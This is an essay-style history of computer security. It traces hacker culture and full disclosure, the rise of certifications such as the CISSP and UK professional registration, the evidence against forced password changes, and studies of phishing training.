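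Hobbyist hackers learned from magazines, online forums, chat channels, conventions, the source code of one another's tools, and textbooks that other hackers recommended. *Hacker Curriculum* (Bratus, 2007) describes three habits that these sources encouraged: inspecting a system at every level down to the individual bits, feeding it data they had made themselves, and guessing how its programmers had interpreted the standard. For example, in 1998 Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed that attackers could hide from an intrusion detection system, which watches a network for attacks, by exploiting differences in how computers reassemble large messages sent in pieces. The attacker sends pieces that the monitor assembles into something harmless and the target assembles into an attack.

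The Orange Book had judged products against a model of a secure system, whereas hackers started from the product. Bratus's evidence comes from teaching and from reading hacker publications, not from a measured comparison of students. Still, others also saw something worth learning from hackers. The US Naval Postgraduate School sent a team to the hacking contest at DEF CON, the largest American hacker convention, and won it in 2004. Hackers and professionals also overlapped from the start, since many hackers had jobs in the computer industry, as Lunceford (2017) points out in *Reading Phrack*.

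### Bugtraq and full disclosure

On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list about security flaws. At the time, the best-known source of warnings was the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, whose advisories could be vague because its staff might remove details before publishing. Bugtraq had no moderator at first, so nobody could remove details from posts. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, describe the first archived post, in which a hacker discussed a recent CERT advisory. A mathematician at the University of Florida replied that the post contained exactly the information he wanted, without the "legal noise".

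People with email addresses at NASA and at MITRE, where Bell and LaPadula had written their rules, soon corresponded with hackers on the list. Goerzen and Coleman call the list a "trading zone". Administrators got details for checking their own machines, and hackers got a place to earn the trust of people who might otherwise have reported them. In 1995 Chasin introduced moderation to reduce the noise, and moderators later also kept out stolen credit card numbers and attack programs containing Trojan horses.

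Bugtraq made it normal to publish the details of a flaw openly instead of telling only the vendor, a practice called full disclosure, but it did not invent the idea. flyingpenguin's blog post *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure* notes that the programmer Wietse Venema was arguing for it in 1992, and that in 1993 he and Dan Farmer published a guide to testing one's own site by breaking into it.

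Supporters of public disclosure argued that the underground often knew about a flaw already, so secrecy kept only the defenders ignorant. They also argued that vendors ignored private reports because customers could not see the flaw and fixing it cost money. Companies were often indifferent when members of the L0pht, a group of Boston hackers, reported bugs. According to a Daily Herald feature, company officials would ask, "Does anybody else know about this?"

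Opponents replied that publishing flaws also taught attackers, and that threatening to publish unless a vendor acted was close to extortion. Marcus Ranum, a security engineer, argued against full disclosure in USENIX's *Network Police Blotter* under the heading "The Slaughter of the Innocents". A columnist in Information Security Magazine (2001) asked where the published information came from, since few people discover anything new. If most attackers could not have found a flaw on their own, publishing it might create more attackers than it stopped.

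The two sides therefore disagreed on two questions of fact: how often attackers already knew about a flaw, and whether vendors would fix it without publicity. Nobody could answer the first with confidence, because attackers do not announce what they know. Weld Pond, a member of the L0pht, gave some evidence on the second in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*, reporting that Microsoft and Lotus had recently taken as little as two weeks to fix flaws the L0pht had found, while researchers who never intended to publish got a very different response from vendors. Weld Pond had an interest in the answer, and the evidence comes from only a few people's experiences, but the comparison suggests that the threat of publication mattered.

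Weld Pond reasoned that if vendors now responded quickly, it made sense to tell them first. Hackers and vendors later worked out a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes after the fix is ready, or earlier if the vendor refuses to act. This gives the vendor time, while the finder can still threaten to publish. Some companies added bug bounties, which are payments for reporting a flaw, so that a finder could gain something without a public fight. These arrangements settled who should hear first, but not how long a finder should wait or whether to release a working attack when many customers have yet to install the fix.

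### White, gray and black hats

Hackers also needed to tell employers which of them were safe to hire, so they adopted the coloured hats of old Westerns as labels. In Bratus's definitions, white hats oppose the abuse of computer systems on ethical grounds. Gray hats may break some laws but want to warn the people at risk and limit the damage. Black hats act for personal gain, whatever harm they cause.

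This vocabulary separated hacking skill from crime. Bratus observes that people do not distrust locksmiths after reading about one who robbed a safe, and Schneier's *What is a Hacker?* compares good and bad hackers to good and bad electricians. Some hackers dropped their pseudonyms so that employers could credit them with their work. But the hat colours were ambiguous, because a gray hat's good intentions are hard to verify, and people who published a working attack could call themselves white hats while a vendor called them criminals.

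### The campaign against Microsoft

Microsoft was the hackers' favourite target. It was selling Windows NT as a more secure alternative to the Unix operating system, and by 1997 NT's flaws took up so much of the Bugtraq mailing list that a consultant started a separate list for them.

In March 1997 a programmer named Jeremy Allison released pwdump, which let anyone with administrator access copy NT's list of password hashes. A hash is a scrambled password that is hard to unscramble, but an attacker with the list can scramble millions of guesses the same way and look for matches. A L0pht program called L0phtCrack did this. Weld Pond later testified that experts had expected cracking an NT password to take thousands of years, but L0phtCrack took days or even hours. Microsoft responded to pwdump by saying that NT had no flaw and that customers should protect their administrator accounts. This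 was partly fair, since pwdump required such an account, but Microsoft did not explain why the hashes gave so little protection once somebody had them.

That July, three of the critics had dinner with Microsoft employees in Las Vegas. One of them called the dinner a good first effort. Another, the L0pht's Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, nearly walked out after seven minutes. The hackers went on releasing tools that were harder to ignore. The best known was Back Orifice, which let even a beginner take control of somebody else's Windows computer, with or without the owner's consent. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Hacking Security*, explain the strategy with the L0pht's slogan, "make the theoretical practical". Vendors had been dismissing flaws as theoretical, but they could hardly do so once anyone could download the attack. As opponents of full disclosure warned, people who meant harm could download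 it too.

In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority. The company recruited hackers, including Window Snyder, who had worked alongside L0pht members. Snyder started a conference called BlueHat to bring outside hackers to Microsoft. Goerzen and Coleman credit the campaign with damaging Microsoft's reputation until the company had to change. They also point out that the dot-com boom, the Year 2000 bug and the attacks of 11 September 2001 all increased spending on security. The campaign helps explain why much of that money went to hackers, though it can't explain why spending rose.

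### The L0pht in the Senate

Seven members of the L0pht testified to a Senate committee on 19 May 1998. They wore suits and, as a condition of appearing, used their hacker names. *S. Hrg. 105-609*, the official record, shows that their backgrounds varied. Space Rogue had no formal computer training, while Weld Pond had studied computer engineering and had worked in commercial software for more than ten years.

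Senator Fred Thompson, the chairman, asked whether the seven could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. Mudge answered that one of them could do it by cutting off the big network companies from one another. This made headlines, although CBS News reported that some experts suspected hyperbole. Mudge had a real flaw in mind. Space Rogue says in Decipher's oral history *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025) that it was in the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange information about where to send traffic, and that vendors had patched it before the hearing.

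Peter Neumann, who had defended proofs of design in the 1980s, testified that morning before the L0pht did and came to similar conclusions. He told the senators that the Orange Book's criteria were inadequate and had not kept up with networks. The senators therefore heard from both a veteran of the old canon and outsiders to it that the products on sale were insecure and that companies had little reason to improve them. Thompson thanked the hackers for showing that "the emperor has no clothes".

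The hearing improved the hackers' standing more than it improved internet security. Engineers later produced a standard for a more secure version of the protocol, but Weld Pond complains in the oral history that nobody had implemented it about eighteen years later.

### Acceptance and its opponents

In 2000 the L0pht joined @stake, a new investor-backed security consultancy. Hackers were still only partly accepted. Computerworld's *Hackers Are Your Friends* reported that no major corporate client would say publicly that it had hired the firm's hackers. Later that year @stake offered a job to Mark Abene, a well-known hacker, then withdrew the offer because of his past (Poulsen, 2000, *@Stake jilts Phiber Optik*).

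Some hackers accused the L0pht of selling out. Katie Moussouris, who later worked at @stake, recalls in Decipher's *Nothing's Going to Last Forever* (2025) that one could grieve for the lost purity of the craft and still value the jobs that commercial work had created. Others wanted no part in the new profession. In the early 2000s, a loose movement called anti-security opposed publishing flaws. Many vendors did too, but many in the movement objected because they thought this knowledge belonged to the underground alone. As the security business kept growing, some of them began breaking into white hats' computers in a campaign they called Project Mayhem. They succeeded so often that professionals came to regard being hacked as a rite of passage.

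A more lasting objection concerned whom security was for. Citizen Lab, a research group founded at the University of Toronto in 2001, used the professionals' methods to investigate surveillance of activists and dissidents. These critics argued that reporting flaws to companies and governments was not enough if governments also bought hacking tools to use against their own citizens. Goerzen and Coleman agree with much of this and think hackers lost their "oppositional edge" when they took jobs in industry.

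The people who joined @stake and Microsoft came from only part of the hacker underground, which did not become a profession as a whole. In *The Professionalization of Hackers*, Ulrich, Müller and Flowers (2023) analysed 30 years of underground hackers' communications and found three waves. The first brought in learning and creativity, the second intrusion and crime, and the third politics and cyberwarfare. They call the result a paradox because society treats underground hacking as a crime, while companies and governments use it for innovation, defence and even warfare.

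### How hackers' knowledge entered the canon

Hackers' knowledge outlasted the arguments about who they were. By 2007 the SANS Institute, a large training company, was teaching their techniques to security staff. *Hacker Curriculum* (Bratus and Masone, 2007) described a simulated network where university students could practise safely. A security course at Wellesley College listed Bugtraq and Aleph One's article among its resources. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* calls that article "academic-quality".

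The first canon also had able critics, but they were easier to dismiss. Defenders of the official model could say that McLean's System Z was a machine nobody would build. That argument would not have worked on an administrator who had just used L0phtCrack to recover the staff's real passwords. The military's tiger teams had also broken into real systems in the 1970s, but they worked for the owners. Hackers published their tools, so customers, journalists and rival companies could repeat the results. Even so, Microsoft held out for about five years.

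The field then hired many of the people who had corrected it, and they brought their way of seeing the problem with them. Alex Stamos, who had worked at @stake and later ran security at Facebook, told an academic security conference in 2019 that the profession had focused on the smaller part of the problem. In his view, most people harmed by technology suffer from what the industry calls abuse, in which someone uses a product's normal functions to hurt another person. A man who harasses a former partner through an ordinary account exploits no bug that a penetration test could find.

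## How did security become a credentialed discipline?

A hacker who posted a working attack on Bugtraq proved their skill, because any reader could check that the attack worked. Most security work leaves no such proof. If a company has had no break-ins, its administrator may be excellent, or nobody may have tried to break in, and an employer who knows little about security cannot tell which. While hackers were posting their attacks, several groups of security professionals set out to solve this problem with an exam.

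### ISC2 and the CISSP

In 1989 these groups formed the International Information System Security Certification Consortium, now called ISC2. In *Professional Certification for Information Systems Security Practitioners*, Fites (1990) argued that the discipline was mature enough to certify its members, and that an exam would help employers hire and help skilled people stand out. It would also help novices, because creating it would require writing down what they were supposed to know. Fites hoped that certification would bring prestige to the whole security community, and expected the first exam by September 1991.

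ISC2's *30 year anniversary of CISSP* (2024) dates the first Common Body of Knowledge to 1992 and the CISSP certification to 1994. Nearly 50 people earned the certification in its first year. By then security was losing the shared model that Bell, LaPadula and the Orange Book had supplied, but an exam needed only a list of topics. People who disagreed about what security meant could still accept that a professional should know something about cryptography, law and physical security.

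A CISSP candidate normally needs five years of paid experience and must pass the exam, accept a code of ethics, and be endorsed by someone who already holds an ISC2 certification. The certification lasts three years, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) Certification*. Holders renew it with 120 credits of continuing education and an annual fee, and ISC2 can revoke it. The CISSP therefore has most of the six mechanisms that the National Academies listed, but not a set course of study or a licence.

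### Who decides what is on the exam?

ISC2 divides its Common Body of Knowledge into subject areas called domains. There were ten until 2015, when ISC2 merged them into eight, and cryptography and physical security lost domains of their own. Law and business continuity moved into a broad domain called Security and Risk Management, as a course listing on a US government training site shows (NICCS's *Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP)*). The weights have barely moved since. ISC2's *Changes to CISSP Exam Weighting* (2023) gives the share of the exam that each domain receives:

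| Domain | From May 2021 | From April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security and Risk Management | 15% | 16% |
| Asset Security | 10% | 10% |
| Security Architecture and Engineering | 13% | 13% |
| Communication and Network Security | 13% | 13% |
| Identity and Access Management | 13% | 13% |
| Security Assessment and Testing | 12% | 12% |
| Security Operations | 13% | 13% |
| Software Development Security | 11% | 10% |

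The questions can change while the weights stay the same, but some of the content is old too. Under the 2024 outline, candidates still need to understand Bell and LaPadula's model.

ISC2 revises each exam through what it calls a job task analysis (ISC2, 2024). First, volunteers who hold ISC2 certifications remove outdated tasks from the exam outline and propose new ones. ISC2 then emails a survey to certification holders, who rate how important each task is and how often they do it. A second group of volunteers uses the answers to finalize the outline and decide how many questions each domain gets.

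Each of these steps takes six to nine months, so a full revision takes a year and a half to a little over two years. ISC2 normally starts one every three years. By the time a new outline replaces the old one, some of the exam may rest on judgments about five years old. ISC2 can shorten the cycle, and it runs brief surveys between revisions to identify new tools. But it has also fallen behind schedule, and its *2025 Annual Report* acknowledges that the outlines of its three advanced certifications had gone several years without an update.

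The choice of judges may matter more than the speed. They all hold ISC2 certifications, and they answer questions largely about their current work. This is a sensible way to test whether someone can do an existing job, but it is less likely to reveal what the job leaves out. If few security staff deal with harassment through ordinary accounts, the problem Alex Stamos complained about, that work will score low for frequency however much harm it might prevent. Respondents can suggest missing tasks, but one of them has to notice the gap.

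### From voluntary certificate to condition of employment

For its first decade the CISSP was voluntary, though employers could ask for it. The US Defense Department changed this for its own staff and contractors with *Information Assurance Training, Certification, and Workforce Management* (2004), better known as Directive 8570. "Information assurance" was the department's name for security. The directive required certification for managers of this work and for "privileged users", such as administrators, who have control over a system. It also ordered every part of the department to "professionalize" these staff, and made their certification status part of the department's measure of mission readiness.

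A Department of Defense manual, *Information Assurance Workforce Improvement Program* (2005), set out the details. It sorted jobs into technical and management categories with three levels each, and listed approved certifications for every level, including the CISSP for senior posts. The rules applied to anyone who did the work, whatever their job title, including a mechanic or an infantry soldier who looked after a computer system.

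New civilian employees and contractors in technical posts had to agree, as a "condition of employment", to obtain the right certification. New staff had six months to do so, and existing staff up to four years. People who missed the deadline lost privileged access, and managers had to move them to other duties or have a certified colleague supervise them directly. A senior official could waive the requirement for up to six months if the unit was badly short of staff. The government paid for its own employees' training and certification.

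Defence contractors' staff had to be certified before they started work, and new contracts had to include this requirement. A firm that wanted defence business therefore had a reason to prefer certified applicants, even if its managers thought little of the exam. No law restricted the practice of security, but for people seeking this work, certification served partly as a licence.

The Department of Defense replaced the directive with *DoDD 8140.01* (2015) in August 2015, but the old manual stayed in force for another seven and a half years. The manual's successor, *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023), covers many more jobs and is less strict about certifications. Staff can now show basic knowledge with a degree, a training course or a certification, and within limits they can offer experience instead. They must also show on the job that they can do the work,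 which passing a multiple-choice exam does not prove. Individual commands may set stricter rules. A description on NIST's website presented the draft manual as a move away from a "compliance-based approach".

The new system is still only partly in place. An unofficial guide, dcwf-com.pages.dev's *8140.03 Implementation*, gives February 2027 as the deadline for the last groups of staff to show on-the-job competence. AFCEA (2026), a military communications association, published slides from an April 2026 summit that show the Army and the Air Force still collecting qualification data by hand, and the department had not yet included contractors in its annual count.

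### Certifying people to break in

In 2003, the training company EC-Council began to offer a credential for hacking skills, the Certified Ethical Hacker certification. The Defense Department approved it for some network-defence jobs in 2010. Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of technology and security, wrote about this kind of credential in *Certifying "Ethical Hackers"* (2018).

An exam can test whether a candidate knows how to break into a network, but not what the candidate will do with that knowledge in five years. Certifiers therefore rely on codes of ethics, which let them expel people after a violation. The National Academies considered such codes mostly harmless but saw two difficulties for security. A narrowly worded code could forbid legitimate attacks, such as those of a military unit. It could also, at least in the short run, make it harder to hire people with a record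 of illegal hacking who might now help defenders. Even without such a code, Mark Abene had lost a job offer from @stake because of his past.

### Universities and official frameworks

The US government also set standards for university security courses. In 1999 the NSA, whose evaluators had graded products against the Orange Book, began designating universities as centres of academic excellence in security. To qualify, a university had to show that its courses covered government training standards. NIST later led the National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education (NICE), whose 2017 framework described 52 job roles and listed the tasks, knowledge and skills that each requires. The Defense Department based its own list of roles partly on this work.

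The first global curriculum guidelines, known as CSEC2017, came from a group of computing societies led by the Association for Computing Machinery. They cover eight areas, from data security to societal security, and include several ideas that teachers are meant to cover in every area. One is adversarial thinking, which Bratus had found missing from the standard courses a decade earlier. The guidelines are advice, so a department can adopt them without teaching students to attack systems.

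Britain's CyBOK appeared in 2019 with 19 areas and gained two more in 2021, one of them on formal methods such as the proofs required for an A1 grade. These documents differ partly because NICE started from jobs and CyBOK from the published literature, while ISC2 asks the people who already hold its certifications. A topic can therefore be central to one list and marginal in another without either list being wrong.

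### Was security ready to become a profession?

By 2010 the American government was worried about a shortage of skilled defenders, and a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed better certification as part of the answer. In its report, *A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity*, the commission argued that existing certificates gave employers a false sense of security because they tested whether people could document compliance with rules more than whether they could reduce risk. It wanted technically demanding certifications with a supervised practical component.

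Three years later the National Academies' committee was more cautious. It judged security work too varied for one set of professional requirements, because the work ranged from help-desk support to the design of secure systems, and much of it depended on management, psychology or knowledge of a particular organisation. The committee also thought the technology and the threats were changing too quickly. It suggested in its summary that it might be better to encourage credentials than to require them.

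The committee found one clear exception, digital forensics for use in court. An examiner who recovers files from a suspect's laptop needs narrow expertise and follows procedures set largely by law, so certification with regular retesting suits the work well. Even here, some agencies that employed examiners did not favour certification by an outside body.

For everything else, the committee set out three trade-offs. The first is that professionalisation can both attract people and keep them out. A recognised profession makes a career visible to students who might not have considered it, but the cost of a degree or certification stops some of them from entering. New requirements can also drive out people already doing the work, such as general IT staff who moved into security. A purely technical exam may exclude people whose strength is in dealing with users or managers.

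Employers face the second trade-off, between useful information and false certainty. A certification provides some information about an applicant, but a company that relies on it too heavily may reject a self-taught hacker who would have been the best choice. Companies with no security experts of their own find certifications most useful because they have few other ways to judge applicants, but they are also the least able to notice when a certification is misleading. Some practitioners leave certifications off their résumés for fear of looking less technically able.

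The third trade-off is that an agreed standard is valuable but can become obsolete or rigid. ISC2's slow revisions show how a standard can become obsolete. Its continuing-education rule is a remedy for rigidity, although earning credits by watching webinars does not prove that someone has learned much.

The committee gave two criteria for deciding when to professionalize an occupation. First, the occupation should have well-defined characteristics: stable core knowledge, clear boundaries with other jobs, a career ladder and agreed ethical standards. It need not have all of these, but the more it has, the readier it is. Second, there should be credible evidence of a deficiency in the workforce, a convincing argument that the proposed measure would fix it, and benefits that outweigh the drawbacks.

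The second criterion is easy to skip. Suppose an agency suffers repeated break-ins and decides to certify its administrators. An exam on firewalls may help if the break-ins happen because the administrators don't know how to configure a firewall. But if they happen because nobody will pay to replace ten-year-old software, certifying the administrators won't stop them.

The commission and the committee both doubted that existing certifications identified the best people, but they disagreed about the remedy. The commission thought a harder, more practical exam could identify them, while the committee doubted that most of the field was settled enough for anyone to know what such an exam should test. Neither could point to good evidence that organizations with certified staff had fewer break-ins, and people in the field still disagree about whether they do.

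### Credentials in 2026

ISC2 had 270,764 members and associates at the end of 2025, up from 167,396 four years earlier. Growth slowed to 3 per cent in 2025, from 16 per cent the year before. The largest count for a single certification in its annual report is 191,036, evidently for the CISSP, which ISC2 calls its most widely held. ISC2's revenue was almost $99 million, so the list of what security professionals should know also supports a large business. More than 1,800 volunteers helped develop ISC2's exams in 2025.

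Britain has gone further towards a single profession. A group of professional and certification bodies launched the UK Cyber Security Council in 2021 to set common standards, and it obtained a royal charter, the traditional British mark of a recognised profession. Sources disagree about when the charter was granted. The Privy Council, which advises the monarch on charters, lists the order approving it in its *List of Business* (2021) for 10 November 2021, and dates the grant to that day and the sealing to 3 March 2022. The Charity Commission's *Governing document* entry for the Cyber Security Council gives the later date as the grant.

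In early 2022 the UK government asked whether it should go beyond a charter and regulate the profession by law. *Embedding standards and pathways across the cyber profession by 2025* (2022) reports the 680 responses. Individuals sent 86 per cent of them, and most of these individuals opposed government intervention, but most organisations favoured it. Fifty-eight per cent of individuals also opposed a central register of practitioners, while 57 per cent of organisations wanted one. The National Academies had warned that members of a new profession may seek a monopoly for their own benefit, but here practitioners were more reluctant than organisations. Many feared that regulation would worsen the staff shortage or shut out people who had experience but no certificates.

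The government decided not to regulate "at this point in time". It backed a voluntary register and said it might reconsider if too few people joined. It also accepted the Council's plan for professional standards in 16 specialisms. CyBOK was not meant to constrain anyone, but within three years the Council had used it to help decide how to divide the country's security profession into those specialisms.

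The standards for all 16 specialisms were due by 2025, but the UK Cyber Security Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements* (2025) lists six in operation and two more in development. The Council approved 386 people for the register in the year to March 2025, up from 231 the year before. Public money helped 306 people with registration that year, so many of those who joined may have been unwilling to pay the full price. Most of the Council's income came from a government grant, and its trustees warned of "material uncertainty" about whether its commercial income would grow as forecast.

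In April 2026 the Council opened an entry-level title, Associate, to general applications. *UK cyber council launches title for first-time entrants* (Salivio, 2026) reported that Associate sits below Practitioner, Principal and Chartered, and that the register had more than 1,000 people. The register covers only a small part of the profession, since British security firms alone employ the equivalent of 69,600 full-time staff, according to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026), and many more security people work for banks, hospitals and other organisations.

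Giles Grant, the Council's chief executive, argues in teiss' *The Associate Cyber Security Professional registration* that a certificate shows what someone knew at one moment, whereas people on the register accept an ethical code and commit to 75 hours of professional development over three years. The contrast is weaker for the CISSP, whose holders accept similar conditions. ISC2, which awards the CISSP, is one of the four bodies that the Council has licensed to assess applicants for its titles.

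The Council wants to make registration compulsory for everyone in the field. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee received a proposal in the name of the UK Cyber Security Council to write the titles into a bill on cyber resilience. One amendment would have required companies that manage other firms' computer systems to use staff whose competence was "demonstrated with regard to" the titles. The covering letter came from the commercial director of The Cyber Scheme, another licensed assessor, which would presumably gain business from such a rule.

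The UK government has begun to use the titles for its own security staff. *A new cyber profession for government* (July 2026) describes a separate career structure for them, with roles matched to the requirements for Practitioner, Principal and Chartered status. The Defense Department also started with its own staff, but it made certification compulsory from the outset, while the British government has so far offered the titles mainly as a route to promotion.

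## What did security gain and lose by professionalizing?

Governments and employers have asked security staff for credentials for more than twenty years, assuming that credentials lead to better security. That assumption is hard to check, and most claims about the gains and losses are judgments. Researchers have had more success testing the rules and training that security professionals prescribed for everyone else. Some of these did little good, including the rule that people must change their passwords every few months, which lasted for decades.

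### What credentials gained and cost

The clearest gain is a common vocabulary. A security manager who moves from a bank to a hospital can talk about confidentiality and integrity and expect colleagues to know the difference. Defined roles and career ladders probably help too. The National Academies' committee expected them to help workers find suitable jobs and employers find suitable workers. It added that a certificate shows interest and commitment as well as competence, so an employer may learn something from it even when the exam is a poor test of skill.

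The value of ethical rules is harder to judge, because most people who obey a code would probably have behaved well anyway. Security people have certainly found it easier to get a hearing. By 2026 a British council with a royal charter was proposing its titles for inclusion in a bill. But senators had already listened to the L0pht in 1998, when it was a group of outsiders with hacker names and no profession behind them.

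Professionalization mainly disadvantages people who come to security by unusual routes. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists the CISSP exam at $749 and the annual fee to keep the certification at $125, a total of $1,124 over the first three years, excluding courses. The requirement of five years' experience is a bigger obstacle. A degree replaces only one of those years, and someone who passes the exam first has six years to acquire the experience. ANSI describes the CISSP as a mid-level certification, not a way into the field, so an employer who requires it for a junior post is not using it as intended.

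Some practitioners suspect that certificates mostly benefit the people who hold them and the personnel departments that ask for them. In SecurityInfoWatch's *So What is it I Do, Again?* (2013), the security author John McCumber complained that certificates let employers avoid matching skills to jobs. In his example, a job calls for a "Bravo256", and Sally gets it because she is certified as one. He compared the certifying bodies to medieval guilds, which promised townspeople good work while keeping their members' fees high and their rivals out. The suspicion is plausible, but the column gives no figures on salaries or rejected applicants. Many British practitioners also opposed regulation in 2022, which is slight evidence against it.

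The National Academies' committee relied on expert judgment too, and it warned against treating professionalization as a stand-in for quality. Comparing companies with and without certified staff would not show whether certification improves security. A company that pays for certified staff probably also pays for newer software and better monitoring, so it might suffer fewer break-ins even if the certificates were worthless. It might also report more break-ins because its staff notice more of them.

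Studies of training face the same difficulty. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the training prevented the incidents. The US Defense Department could have run a better test when it made certification compulsory. It gave existing staff up to four years to comply, so some units presumably finished well before others, and it could have compared break-ins between the two groups in the meantime.

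### The password rules

Password rules are easier to study than credentials because researchers can examine the passwords people choose under them. The rules are older than the document usually blamed for them. Cryptosmith's *The Strong Password Dilemma* names a 1985 Defense Department guideline as an early and important source, which recorded what administrators were already doing. Changing passwords regularly made some sense at the time. Cracking one could take a computer several months, so a user who changed it every month might stay ahead of the attacker. A change could also lock out an intruder nobody had noticed.

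NIST gave the rules new authority with a guideline for federal agencies by Burr, Dodson and Polk (2004). NIST's record dates the first version to June 2004, though newspapers usually say 2003. The guideline used entropy to measure how hard a password is to guess. If a computer picks a password at random from 2^H equally likely ones, the password has H bits of entropy, and an attacker who makes N different guesses succeeds with probability N / 2^H.

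The government set limits on this probability. According to Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005), its lowest security level allowed at most a 1 in 1,024 chance that someone would guess a password during its lifetime, and the next level allowed 1 in 16,384. A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so an attacker who gets nine guesses has a 9 in 10,000 chance, which meets the lowest level's limit. A tenth guess would exceed it. The PIN can never meet the next level's limit, because even one guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

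An administrator could make passwords harder to guess by requiring more entropy or limiting failed attempts, and a draft of the guideline (NIST (2004)) suggested both. Shortening a password's lifetime also helps in theory, since it leaves less time for guessing. But this arithmetic assumes that passwords are random, and people don't choose them at random. Someone who must include three digits will often add "123" to the end of a weak password, and people who write password-cracking programs allow for that.

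According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Bill Burr, the guideline's first-named author, looked for data on real passwords but found none available, and was under pressure to finish. *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) reports that his appendix recommended using a range of character types and changing passwords every 90 days. Many organisations adopted both rules. In 2017 Burr, by then retired, told the Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret."

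By 2004, researchers already had some evidence of how users coped with password rules. In the 1990s, the telephone company BT asked Angela Sasse, a specialist in how people use technology, why its staff had so much trouble with passwords, because their calls were driving up help desk costs. She concluded that the rules were too difficult to follow (Infosecurity Magazine). In 1999, Anne Adams and Sasse published *Users Are Not the Enemy*, based on 139 questionnaires and 30 long interviews. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they linked their passwords through some common element. When required to change a password, many just increased the number at the end (name1, name2, name3).

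These were self-reports, and a link between old and new passwords that is obvious to the user might still be hard for an attacker to guess. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter measured this difficulty in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010). They obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 defunct accounts at the University of North Carolina. The accounts had given access to email and payroll records, so their owners had good reason to protect them. The university made everyone change passwords every three months and banned reuse for a year. Each password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a special character.

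The researchers first cracked as many of the passwords as they could, which gave them 7,752 accounts with at least one known password and a later one to attack. They then simulated an intruder who had stolen an old password and wanted to get back in after a forced change. Their program made small edits like those people make, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2" or "dance#7" into "dance#78", and could apply up to three edits in a row from a list of 534. The researchers used the passwords from four fifths of the accounts to decide which edits the program should try first, then tested it on the remaining fifth.

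With unlimited guesses, which an attacker would have against a stolen encrypted file, for instance, the program found 41 per cent of the later passwords, in under three seconds each on average. A login page usually locks the account after a few wrong guesses, but even there the program could break 17 per cent of accounts with a shorter list of 50 edits, and it needed fewer than five guesses on average when it succeeded. Among people who had already made such edits at an earlier change, the full program's success rate rose to 63 per cent.

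Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts by password strength, using NIST's method of estimating entropy. The program found 54 per cent of the later passwords in the weakest fifth of accounts and 22 per cent in the next fifth, but between 40 and 44 per cent in the three strongest fifths. The researchers suggested that people who had worked hard to invent one good password were unwilling to do it again three months later. If so, requiring more complex passwords made the forced changes less useful.

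The 41 per cent is somewhat too high as an estimate for all accounts, because it leaves out those whose passwords the researchers could not crack. But even if the program had failed on every account they left out, it would still have broken about 31 per cent of the total. The study had no comparison group of users who could keep their passwords, so it can't show whether forced changes led people to choose weaker ones to begin with. Most of the changes did defeat this program, so the study doesn't show that they were useless. It does show that the benefit was much smaller than the rule's supporters had assumed, while every user had to change passwords four times a year.

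Official advice changed slowly. SANS, the training company, credits several people with fighting the old rules for years, including Sasse, Cormac Herley and Per Thorsheim, who ran a conference about passwords. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre joined them. According to the security blog Bentham's Gaze, NIST's rewritten guideline of June 2017 largely followed the centre's 2015 advice. The new guideline recommended that organisations stop requiring regular password changes, 18 years after Adams and Sasse's study and seven years after the study of the North Carolina accounts.

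NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) turned the recommendation into a prohibition. Organisations may no longer require regular password changes or particular types of character, though they must still force a change if there is evidence that someone else has obtained the password. Passwords must have at least 15 characters if nothing else protects the account, or eight if the user also needs something like a code from a phone. Organisations must reject passwords that are common or that attackers have stolen elsewhere. NIST now regards length as a primary factor in a password's strength, and notes that complexity makes no difference when a user types the password into a fake website or malicious software records the keystrokes.

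Some websites still follow the old rule and tell people to change their passwords every month or two. NIST writes its guideline for federal agencies, so it does not bind most private companies. An administrator who has heard the evidence might still keep the rule, because following standard advice gives them an excuse if there is a break-in, while dropping it means defending the decision to managers and auditors who may never have read the research. This is what critics mean by compliance replacing judgment, and it can happen even when everyone involved is capable and diligent.

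However, a shared standard can spread corrections as well as mistakes. Before 2017, users who objected to forced password changes were contradicting the official advice. Some users now report these requirements to websites as security flaws and quote NIST's clause against them.

### Users as the weak point

Adams and Sasse's title was a reply to security staff who saw careless users as the problem. Framing the problem that way suggests giving users stricter rules and more training, whereas if the system asks too much of them, the solution is to change the system. Security departments have continued to invest heavily in training, especially against phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get people to reveal their passwords or install malicious software. The University of California, San Diego, for example, urges its employees to "Be a Human Firewall".

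The university's hospital system tested this approach in a randomised trial on 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023, and Ho and colleagues analysed the results. It sent each employee a simulated phishing email about once a month and recorded who clicked on the link. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw training material, which was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and gave either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them.

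On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the differences between emails. The table gives the click rates for six of the ten emails.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.62% | 1.52–2.41% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.44% | 0.97–1.27% |
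| Enrolment for benefits | 9.02% | 6.67–7.01% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.39% | 16.37–20.07% |
| Dress code | 29.96% | 26.88–27.41% |
| Vacation policy | 31.02% | 29.85–31.99% |

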